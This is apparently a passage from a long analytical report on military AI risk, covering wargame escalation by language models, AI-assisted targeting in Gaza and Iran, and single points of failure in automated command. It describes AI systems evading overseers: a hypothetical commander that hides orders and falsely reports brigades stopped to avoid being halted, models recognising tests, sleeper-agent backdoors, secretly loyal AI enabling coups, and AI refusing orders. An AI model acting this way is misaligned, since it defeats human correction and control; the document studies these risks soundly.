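Payne's models may have escalated because his game rewarded it. The rules gave territory to the more aggressive side. They also made threats against cities count for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. Models may also behave differently in games than in real crises. Touchent reports that several models refused to say whether to launch a nuclear strike when asked directly, but all nine in the study would consider one as a move in an academic game.

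However, the rules do not fully explain the results, because the three models played under the same rules and behaved very differently. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 gave up victories to avoid escalation. A real armed force would also give its system objectives, and might measure success by ground held, as in the example of the planner that broke a truce. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that language models are warlike by nature, but weaker against the claim that they could be dangerous when someone gives them a poorly chosen goal.

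The lack of human comparisons is a more serious problem. Payne calls his models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders did not make their decisions under his game's rules, and no human players took part in his tournament. The benchmark has no human answers either. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people playing similar wargames were more cautious, but those studies used different games. Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton quoted by Jacobs, suggests that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. That may be true, but until experts play Payne's game, nobody can say whether the models are more reckless than people, or by how much.

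Developers have also released newer models since these tests. These might be safer, but the 2024 studies do not show a steady trend. GPT-4 was much less violent than GPT-3.5 in Rivera and colleagues' game, but in Lamparth and colleagues' game the newest model matched the experts on the fewest actions. It is also unclear what researchers should look for in the next model. League and Dawson, who ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players, write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that the source of the escalation is still unknown. The rapid replacement of models is itself a problem for an army, because each update makes the earlier tests less useful.

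### A failure without a faulty line

Investigators traced the Patriot's failure at Dhahran to a timing error. No one has found an equivalent error in the language models in these studies. The models processed the instructions, calculated which words were likely to come next and selected among them, as their developers intended. Even so, they sometimes gave reckless advice, or opposite advice on the same question. This kind of failure, in which a program runs as built but produces bad or unpredictable decisions, can be called inconsistent judgement.

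Developers can retrain such a model, and users can change its instructions or temperature. These measures make bad answers less likely but do not remove a known cause, and they may change the model's answers to other questions.

Sceptics can explain part of this as ordinary software failure. Instructions that reward gaining territory and ignore the damage war does are a bad specification. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from a scholarly literature that covers escalation more than de-escalation, which would be a fault in the data. Neither fault is a coding error, and the ship-recognition system that failed in the Arctic had no coding error either.

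But that system's mistakes could be identified, because a vessel either is a missile craft or is not. Experts often disagree about the right response to a crisis, so the benchmark has no answer key. Testers can measure how often a model recommends a nuclear threat, but they have no correct rate to compare it with. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model's military decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation.

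The experiments are not good evidence of misalignment. The models often misled their opponents, and at higher levels of escalation Claude usually went further than it had announced. But the game encouraged bluffing by separating signals from actions, and deceiving an enemy is different from deceiving one's own commander. The approaching deadline is enough to explain GPT-5.2's sudden strike after 18 quiet turns, without assuming a hidden plan. If the deadline was the cause, testers can discover the behaviour by adding deadlines to their trials, whereas a model that was hiding its intentions might behave well in those trials too.

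Human officers also give inconsistent and sometimes reckless advice, but they differ from one another more than copies of one model would. Random variation might keep the copies from all making the same mistake on the same day. But a war would put every headquarters under pressure at once, so a shared tendency to escalate under a deadline could affect them all.

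## AI-assisted targeting under human command

No government has let a language model run a war outside a game. In Gaza and Iran, however, armed forces have used AI to help choose targets while people kept the authority to attack. Some writers conclude that the people directing the machines are the larger risk. Perry World House blames automation bias and adds that even the most autonomous systems usually work in a team with people. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* finds that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. The Insider's opinion piece *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* calls human incompetence the main danger because people tend to overestimate any new technology.

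Officers using an AI targeting system can do harm by trusting a wrong answer, or by acting on right answers if the software lets them attack far more places than before. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) discusses both how software shapes people's responses to its recommendations and how it increases the number of lawful targets that an army can find and attack.

### How a target reaches the list

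Armies differ in the details, but a planned air strike usually goes through steps like these:

1. Intelligence analysts record a person or place as a possible target.
2. Other analysts compare the record with recent evidence, such as satellite images.
3. Staff judge whether an attack would serve the operation's aims, and estimate how many civilians it might kill.
4. A lawyer reviews the target and a commander approves it.
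5. Planners choose a weapon, set the coordinates and schedule the strike.

AI can speed up most of these steps. Two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, are used mainly in the first step, to propose people and buildings to attack. The American Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff prepare whole target lists.

The commander's approval depends heavily on the earlier checks. If the record describes a military compound, he may have no way of knowing that the building has since become a school.

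### Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score at which someone became a target, so they could add targets by lowering that score.

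Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, according to *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of Israeli military personnel. The study cites reports that many operators approved a target in as little as 20 seconds. Abraham's sources said they used the time mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

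The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that compares sources can also produce a ranked list of people. How long officers spent on each name is a factual question, and the military's own logs would be the best evidence. Until someone publishes them, six consistent accounts from insiders are good reason to think some checks were very short, but not enough to establish how common such checks were.

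The checks were also brief by choice. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they would take 18,500 hours, which 50 officers could finish in a little over nine weeks of ordinary working hours. That is slow for an army at war, but possible, and the delay would have come from a human decision about staff and pace.

Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses the system to produce targets quickly, and says that an analyst must independently reach the same conclusion. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021, which works out to about 730 times the earlier rate.

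The increase could kill many more civilians even if Gospel never made a mistake. Suppose each lawful strike kills two civilians on average, which a commander accepts because the target is important. Fifty strikes would kill 100 civilians, and 5,000 would kill 10,000. Testers would find nothing wrong with the software, and a lawyer who reviewed the strikes one at a time might approve them all. Because people decide to attack everything on the list, this is the strongest example for those who consider human direction the larger risk.

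### How far soldiers trust the software

*Black Box Warfare*, the best experimental study of Israeli personnel, found that they trusted AI strike recommendations less than those of human analysts, the opposite of the automation bias that reports about Lavender suggest. Its two experiments used a replica of a real targeting system and had 2,015 participants judge proposed strikes from either an AI system or a human analyst. The gap in trust was larger when a strike would cause high collateral damage and narrowed when the system explained its recommendations.

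Schneier (2026) reprinted the study's summary on his security blog in *AI for Military Support*, where one reader pointed out that it fits badly with reports of 20-second approvals. The difference may be due to the conditions. A participant who knows that researchers are watching and has only a few strikes to consider can more easily be suspicious than an operator who must quickly clear hundreds of names for a commander who wants more targets. Distrust of AI in an experiment also does not show that people can tell which recommendations are wrong.

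Another reader of the blog, summarising the paper's tables, noted that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Improving the software would not remove that influence.

The study's finding that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations also needs some caution. An army should want such evaluations, but an explanation can be no better than its data. A system that justified a strike with three pieces of ten-year-old evidence might persuade an officer who would otherwise have asked for a new photograph.

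### The school in Minab

Old evidence led to a disaster in Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

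The school building had once been part of the neighboring military compound, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards still used. Satellite images showed new construction and other changes going back almost a decade. By 2026 the school had bright blue and pink walls, and sports fields painted on the asphalt.

Three rounds of reporting, all based largely on anonymous officials, have described the investigators' findings. In March, TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* summarised a New York Times report on the preliminary inquiry. According to that report, officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officials were still examining whether AI had played a part.

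*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays the findings of a July CNN report. The Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts that some records needed rechecking, but commanders set them aside in their hurry to start the campaign. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, and much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old.

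Bloomberg later gave the fullest account of the Pentagon's internal investigation. According to Zee News' retelling, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, investigators blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Preparing target lists took hours in earlier wars, but Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Some Central Command staff relied on Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it did not prevent this strike.

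None of these accounts shows that AI selected the school or that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the officials' accounts are consistent with its claims. The officials describe an old record that people failed to correct, and a check that some staff wrongly assumed the software was making. This is an error of omission, in the terms Kahn and colleagues used for the Patriot, because staff took the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

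Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. A simple link between the two might have saved the school without any AI.

Central Command's unit for preventing civilian harm, which might have caught the error, had shrunk from ten people to one after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts. None of the military's civilian-harm staff reviewed the Minab site. If each person can check ten sites a day, a team of ten needs ten days to check 1,000 targets, while one person needs 100 days.

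As of mid-October the Pentagon had not published its report, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release. The evidence so far indicates that old data and human decisions were the main causes and that misplaced trust in software contributed, though the full report may change that balance.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission, without waiting for the Pentagon, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House dismissed the mission's report.

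In Minab, missiles hit a school full of children because the record of the building was outdated. If much of the first day's intelligence was ten years old, every other strike that relied on it carried some of the same risk.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In another incident of the same war, AI itself produced the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported in September that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

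According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

The formatting probably did as much harm as the mistake. Officers might have doubted the answer if they had known it came from a chatbot. Because it was in the usual format, it looked like work that trained analysts had checked, and it circulated through the military on that basis.

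Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had written it. One of CNN's sources said that it "almost started a war". That may be too strong, since China could have responded to a boarding with protests or sanctions. But a mistaken seizure could have led to a clash between two nuclear powers, even though the AI system involved controlled no weapons.

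The software gave a wrong answer, a person passed it on, and other people stopped the operation only because somebody decided to look again at the last moment. The software had no aim of its own. CNN contrasted this danger with AI "going out of control", which technology executives had been warning about that month.

### The case for older safety methods

Some critics think warnings about out-of-control AI add to the danger. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of speculative existential risks and of an arms race with China has weakened engineers' existing methods for making dangerous systems safe. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

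Those methods go back to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. In his scheme, society first decides how much risk it will accept from a technology. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Engineers must then show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays within that limit. They set out the evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that a regulator can examine and reject.

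The limits are numbers. Engineers grade a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, by how often it fails when someone needs it:

| Safety integrity level | Failures when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

The same approach could apply to a check for outdated targets. Suppose 50 records in a list of 1,000 are wrong. A check that misses one in ten of them, which is the bottom of level 1, would let through five bad strikes on average. To reduce the expected number to one, it must miss no more than one in 50. Testers could plant known errors in practice lists. If the check caught 150 in a row, they could be about 95 percent confident that it met that standard. Under such a rule, Central Command would have had to find out before the war whether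 Maven could recognise an outdated record.

Khlaaf and West object that AI companies have changed the meaning of established safety terms. A company's "safety case" may promise that a model will not try to undermine its developers' safeguards, without estimating how likely that is. Tests of a model's general abilities cannot show that it is fit for choosing targets. Aircraft regulators, similarly, certify a specific design and not vehicles in general. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate such models, but Khlaaf and West say that it tested broad capabilities before a unit for rapid experiments replaced it.

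They also reject the common defence that AI only needs to make fewer mistakes than people. They argue that an average human error rate is the wrong standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a fair point about rare failures that affect many targets at once. It is less convincing for a single check on a single record, where an army must choose between a person and a program and should compare their error rates.

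Their description of good practice is more persuasive than their account of why it has weakened. They argue that talk of alignment has separated the word "safety" from reliability, and they cite as a sign of this a speech in which Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But Vance was dismissing safety worries in general, so the speech is little evidence that existential warnings had persuaded him. The arms-race part of the argument has more support. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to remove barriers to military AI, and Ynetnews reports that concern about falling behind China is one reason for the hurry. At Minab, investigators blamed haste, staff cuts and old data, and nobody has traced any of these to a fear of rogue AI.

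The old methods also allow for misalignment. Khlaaf and West define safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way, "including due to the system intent itself". A planner that works around its orders would be a hazard under that definition, and engineers could add it to their list of hazards. But they would have trouble measuring it, because a model that can tell practice from war could pass the test with 150 planted errors.

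### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the end of the week to sign a document granting full access, according to Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*. The Pentagon said it did not want weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses to allow.

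In a public statement that week, Amodei wrote that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not be counted on to show the judgement of trained troops. His stated reason was reliability, not the possibility that advanced AI might escape human control, which Anthropic often warns about. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and accepted that they might one day be essential to national defence.

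Parnas would have recognised Amodei's reason, and it fits the sceptics' view that unreliable software is the main problem. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic fears most, because a supplier arguing with a defence department has good reason to choose the least speculative objection. Amodei also did not give a failure rate at which he would change his mind, the kind of number Khlaaf and West want.

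A ban on fully autonomous weapons would have changed nothing in the recent accidents. People approved the strike at Minab, and in the case of the Chinese ship, a person wrote to a chatbot and passed on its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Maven, a decision-support system, reportedly includes Claude.

### Common harm and the worst harm

These cases show that human-directed systems have done more harm so far than AI acting on its own, partly because armies have rarely used AI without human direction. But the most common harm need not be the worst possible one. Suppose mistakes in AI-assisted targeting kill 1,000 civilians a year, and putting AI in command of a nuclear power's conventional forces creates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million people. AI command would then kill an average of 10,000 people a year, ten times as many as the targeting mistakes, although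 most decades would pass with no deaths from it. If the chance were one in a million, the average would be 100, and the targeting mistakes would kill more. Nobody knows the real probability or can estimate it from the record of past strikes.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology survey of national security experts, found that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The respondents included former senior officials and retired admirals and generals. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, and it records opinions rather than measuring the risk. It is still evidence that people other than technologists worry about such a catastrophe.

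Those who blame human direction can fairly reply that people using AI could cause the same catastrophe. A boarding party acting on a false report could start a war with China even with people in command. The comparison therefore depends on whether people would usually catch such an error in time, as they did with the ship, and on how many human checks AI command would remove.

The two dangers are connected, because weak human approval can lead to full delegation. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment* warns that when recommendations come faster than people can question them, human judgement becomes a matter of procedure. Suppose officers approve 99 percent of a system's targets after 20 seconds each. A commander under attack could reasonably conclude that their approval takes time and adds almost nothing, and switch to an automatic mode like the Patriot's.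 These figures would seem to support him, but they could result either from a system that is nearly always right or from officers who have stopped looking.

Delegation is not inevitable. The Israeli participants in *Black Box Warfare* were wary of the machine when many civilian lives were at stake, and an army could give such people the time and authority to refuse its recommendations. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano argue that people should keep a defined role as systems become more autonomous, but write that whether and how people can do so is still an open question, despite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

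The response to Minab shows how easily software can take on more of the work of targeting. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence for signs that a target is no longer valid, and a person familiar with the function says it has already found some anomalies. It may well save lives. But if staff trust it as they trusted Maven in February, the same software will both prepare the target list and check it, and a single fault could go unnoticed at both steps.

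## A military run by AI at every level

The officers who use Maven can still reject its targets. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, considers a force in which software has replaced those officers too. He argues that a single hack, coup plot or misaligned system might then be enough to subvert a decisive share of a country's military power, because nobody lower in the chain of command could refuse orders.

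### Obedience with exceptions

Torges points out that the commander at the top of a chain of command controls the force only because people at each level carry out their part faithfully. Those people also keep a little independence. A unit may question an order that does not fit what it sees, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. This independence is usually a nuisance to commanders, but it is valuable when a superior gives a corrupt order, because people lower down may not pass it on or carry it out.

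In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, and the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. Two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him and the army went in without him, which shows that one refusal may achieve nothing if enough other people obey.

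According to Torges, automation is already replacing such people at the lowest level. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement that the US Air Force is developing, a pilot directs several drones, which replace human pilots who might have hesitated. A lead drone could then receive a broad objective, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and work out every manoeuvre for the rest, moving the human up a level of command. Torges sees no reason in principle why this should not continue until one person commands a fully automated force. Scharre made a related point, telling Rodriguez that the dramatic change would come in command and control more than in the drones themselves.

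The danger grows well before AI runs every level of the military, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force. A foreign enemy could hack the AI systems, or somebody inside the government could use them to stage a coup. The systems could also make catastrophic mistakes, or pursue aims of their own and remove the human government.

Torges expects governments to end up with such a force without deciding to build one. Autonomous systems do not get tired, and a country may feel it has to automate if its rival does. Nichols, a hobbyist who runs dozens of AI agents on home computers, already wants the Pentagon to organise agents into formations under human commanders and trust them to keep working when they lose contact. He acknowledges that an AI agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable for what happens at its post, so he wants the commander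 to own all of the risk.

### Sixty of 100 commanders

An invented example shows why the number of independent decisions matters. A country's army has 100 brigades, and a plotter needs at least 60 of them to seize power. He orders all 100 commanders to occupy public buildings and arrest members of parliament, supposedly to prevent a terrorist attack. Each commander has a 40% chance of obeying.

If the commanders decide independently, 40 will obey on average. The chance that exactly *k* of them obey is C(100, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* commanders from 100. Adding this up for every *k* from 60 to 100 gives the chance that at least 60 obey, which is about 0.000042, or 4 in 100,000.

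If one AI model decides for all 100 brigades, they all obey or all refuse. The plotter's chance of success rises to 0.4, more than 9,000 times what it was when the brigades decided separately, even though each brigade is just as likely to obey as before.

Splitting the brigades among several models helps less than one might expect:

| Who decides | Chance that at least 60 brigades obey |
|---|---|
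| 100 independent commanders | 0.004% |
| 20 independent models, 5 brigades each | 5.7% |
| 10 independent models, 10 brigades each | 16.6% |
| 5 independent models, 20 brigades each | 31.7% |
| 3 independent models, 33 or 34 brigades each | 35.2% |
| 2 independent models, 50 brigades each | 16.0% |
| 1 model | 40.0% |

Two models are safer than three because the plotter needs 60 brigades and neither model controls that many, so the plotter needs both. With three models, any two are enough. Real models would be less independent than those in the table, since developers train them on much of the same text.

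The 0.4 for a single model reflects uncertainty about whether the order will work on that model at all. Copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question, as Jensen and colleagues found with their nuclear scenarios. If each of the 100 copies decided randomly and independently, the plotter's chance would fall back to 4 in 100,000. But a plotter would look for wording that exploited a weakness in the model, and that wording would probably work on nearly every copy.

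Human commanders are not fully independent either, and if they all believe the same false story, they are no better a safeguard than a single model. For example, the plotter might control the news that reaches them. Half the time his cover story is convincing, and each commander obeys with probability 0.7. The other half it is weak, and each obeys with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.4, but at least 60 commanders now obey about 49 percent of the time.

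An army could therefore lose much of this protection even with an officer in every post. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who rely on the same models lose the variety of thinking that lets people notice what those models miss. If all 100 commanders asked the same adviser whether the terrorist threat was real, its answer could determine what most of them believed.

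The best defense of a single model is that 0.4 is far too high, because a developer might train it to refuse corrupt orders much more reliably than a frightened colonel would. But to match the independent commanders, it would have to obey such orders no more than about 4 times in 100,000. The plotter could also reword the order and try again. If each new wording had a separate 0.4 chance of success and raised no alarm, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be more than 99 percent. A colonel asked ten times to join a coup would probably have told someone, and a model could too if its designers had given it someone to tell.

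### Safeguards from nuclear command

Torges thinks governments could adapt the safeguards they developed for nuclear weapons, which have already put overwhelming force in the hands of a few people.

He calls one kind "integrity of command", meaning that the force acts only on genuine orders. Each order carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and every unit checks the code before it acts. Engineers also protect the systems that carry orders. These measures stop a hacker who breaks into a radio network without the key, but not an enemy who corrupts the AI's judgement, for instance by tampering with its training data or feeding it false sensor readings, two methods that Rosen and Anderson-Samways list. The AI could then respond to a genuine order to defend the border by attacking an ally.

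"Containment" limits how much of the force any one commander or system can reach, and avoids weaknesses that the whole force shares. In the example, no headquarters might control more than 20 brigades, and different suppliers might provide the models. The Eastport panel wanted something similar for missile defence. Containment makes day-to-day coordination noticeably worse and helps only when something has gone badly wrong.

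Neither of these helps much if the person at the top gives a genuine but corrupt order. For that case, Torges proposes "soundness of command", in which more than one party would have to agree before the force could act, or units could refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

He expects commanders to accept the first two safeguards because these protect their own control, but soundness of command restricts the commander, who usually has to agree to it. American nuclear forces fit this prediction. Two officers in a missile launch centre must act together to fire, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

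Leaders also have a legitimate reason to resist these safeguards, because an automated army would sometimes refuse lawful orders. If it received 10,000 lawful orders a day and mistook one in 1,000 for an unlawful one, it would refuse ten lawful orders every day of a war, while a real coup order might never come. An enemy could cause more of these refusals by faking evidence that a rocket launcher was a hospital. A government could reduce these problems by limiting refusals to a few rare acts, such as sending troops against its own parliament, and by requiring a second person's agreement only for very large operations. That person would still have to be someone the leader could not simply dismiss.

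Letting AI systems refuse orders is also hard to reconcile with controlling them. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) calls it "insubordination by algorithm" when an AI system does something its programmers did not anticipate and exceeds its commander's intent. An army that wants its machines to refuse to take part in a coup must permit limited disobedience, and a misaligned system could misuse that permission, for example by declaring an order to stand down unlawful. A short written list of grounds for refusal would make such misuse easier to catch, because a person could check each refusal against it.

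### The CrowdStrike objection

Ordinary software can also fail in many places at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

The crashes happened because CrowdStrike had introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the program that read the rules supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The new rule made it do so, and it read memory it should not have accessed, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not receive the fix, so technicians had to restart them one at a time and delete a file.

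The objection is right about the shared-model example, because nothing in that calculation requires AI. The 100 brigades could instead share a faulty program for checking codes, and a plotter who found the fault could command them all. In both cases, containment would help, as would sending each update to a few units first. A common-mode failure is therefore not by itself evidence that AI command is a new kind of danger.

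The CrowdStrike fault made computers stop working. An army whose vehicles all stopped would be defenceless, and a hostile neighbour might take advantage, but the army would not attack anyone. The fault was also visible within minutes and did not counteract efforts to remove it.

### A fault that plans

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, uses the Patriot accidents to show how misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability. A more capable version of a targeting program will make fewer mistakes if the program was merely weak, but may find more wrong targets if it had learned to look for them. A misaligned system can also pass its tests because its wrong goal happens to produce the right behaviour during testing. Its errors are more likely to build on one another because it keeps pursuing the same wrong goal.

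CNAS describes an AI agent that learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained it to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. In another experiment, people watching through a camera rewarded a robot arm for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Neither system understood that it was misleading anyone.

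An AI commander could pursue a wrong goal far more effectively than ordinary software could. If an update left it with the same tendency to keep advancing as the planner that broke a truce, its operators might notice brigades moving without orders and restore the previous version, as CrowdStrike did. That would fix an ordinary bug, but a system that can predict the reversal might already have placed movement orders in a logistics program that nobody thought to reset. If the operators ask for a status report, it could falsely tell them that every brigade had stopped. If they try to cut off one region, it could already have moved the units it needs somewhere else. To behave this way, the system would need a goal that a halt would prevent it from achieving, enough skill to foresee the halt, and access to the means of avoiding it, but it would not need hatred or consciousness.

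*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes a less dramatic case in which an operator suspends an AI logistics system and the screen confirms it, but an agent to which the system had delegated some work keeps redirecting shipments. The article proposes counting control as lost once those responsible cannot prevent, interrupt or contain a system's unauthorised actions in the time available. This standard is useful because it doesn't require proof of what the machine intended, so it covers both ordinary faults and misaligned systems. Armed forces could test whether they still have control by withdrawing a system's authority under stress, checking independent records to see whether everything stopped, and carrying on the mission without the AI.

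A system that recognised a drill might stop during the drill but not in a war. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, showed signs of suspecting a test in more than 80 percent of some alignment evaluations, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model linked to that suspicion, it misbehaved more often. CNAS acknowledges that the worst behaviour has appeared in experiments, some of them unrealistic, and that some later models misbehaved less than earlier ones. In tests in 2026, agents took harmful actions that nobody had asked for, though Eurasia Review notes that people contained them.

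Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how such failures might spread in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In his scenario, society hands more and more work to automated systems. Some of them have learned to seek influence, and they behave well because that keeps them in their positions. Then a war, disaster or cyberattack disrupts the conditions they operate in. A few systems fail, which makes conditions even less like those the others were trained in, and more of them fail. Once people can no longer recover, the systems that seek influence have no reason to cooperate. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure".

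His scenario combines a CrowdStrike-style cascade with systems that adapt to it. The systems need not communicate, because the same change in circumstances gives each of them the same opportunity. An automated army would be especially vulnerable to this during a war, when the enemy would be trying to disrupt its systems. But the essay is an argument about incentives and gives no estimate of how likely such a failure is. The argument also depends on the systems having already learned to seek influence, which is its most disputed step.

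War might also put less trustworthy systems in charge. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that a government short of time and officers may deploy a system before it is safe, then give it more information and power as staff run out. They studied smaller wars, in which an exhausted administration might have few alternatives. They call this part of their work speculative and decline to quantify it. They also note that commanders like predictable weapons, so the pressures of war could instead lead militaries to choose more trustworthy systems.

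### When the plotter is a person

A leader with an obedient AI army could stage a coup without any system malfunctioning. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, examines several ways a small group might use AI to take power. A head of state could order the armed forces to adopt AI systems loyal to him personally. A few people could also gain sole access to powerful AI and use it to design weapons or plan the takeover.

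Secret loyalties in AI systems, the least familiar route, could let someone with no military rank gain control of an army. The chief executive of an AI company could replace employees with obedient AI systems, leaving fewer people to object, and then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Later generations would inherit the loyalty and help build military systems, until the army depended on software that would act on his behalf when he asked.

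According to the report, armed forces will probably test such systems carefully but are unlikely to find a hidden loyalty reliably, particularly if the company's technology is well ahead of the inspectors'. It cites experiments with "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. CNAS says those models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. The experiments support only one step of the plot, by showing that tests can miss a hidden behaviour. The plot would also need a loyalty that lasted through several generations of models and prompted them to act at the right moment for a coup, which would be much harder to build than a planted response to a trigger.

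This route supports the view that people are the larger danger, since a person chooses the goal. But automation changes what that person can do. Coup plotters have always needed many soldiers to cooperate, and in Moscow in 1991 too few did. In an automated army, plotters might need only a password or a model trained to obey them.

Solving misalignment would not solve Torges's problem, which is that a commander could use an AI army to overthrow his own government. An army that did exactly what its commander intended would never rebel against him, so it would be ideal for a coup. Developers have to decide whether a military system should be loyal to a person, an office or a constitution, and what it should do when these conflict. A coup might kill too few people to count as a global catastrophe by Maas and colleagues' definition, but it could lead to a civil war that killed many more, or put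 a large arsenal under the control of someone nobody could restrain.

### China's simulated commander

The closest reported system to an AI in charge of a whole force is confined to a laboratory. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese military college in Shijiazhuang had built an "AI commander" with the highest authority in computer wargames involving every branch of the armed forces. It has no authority outside the simulation. The college needed it because few senior officers were available for such exercises. The researchers designed it to act like an experienced, level-headed strategist and limited its memory so that it would forget things as a person does.

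The Chinese program resembles Torges's automated force in scale, but it replaces the commander, whereas in his extreme case a person remains at the top and AI fills the ranks below. The brigades under the program are simulated too and obey every order, so the exercises cannot show whether real officers would question a machine commander.

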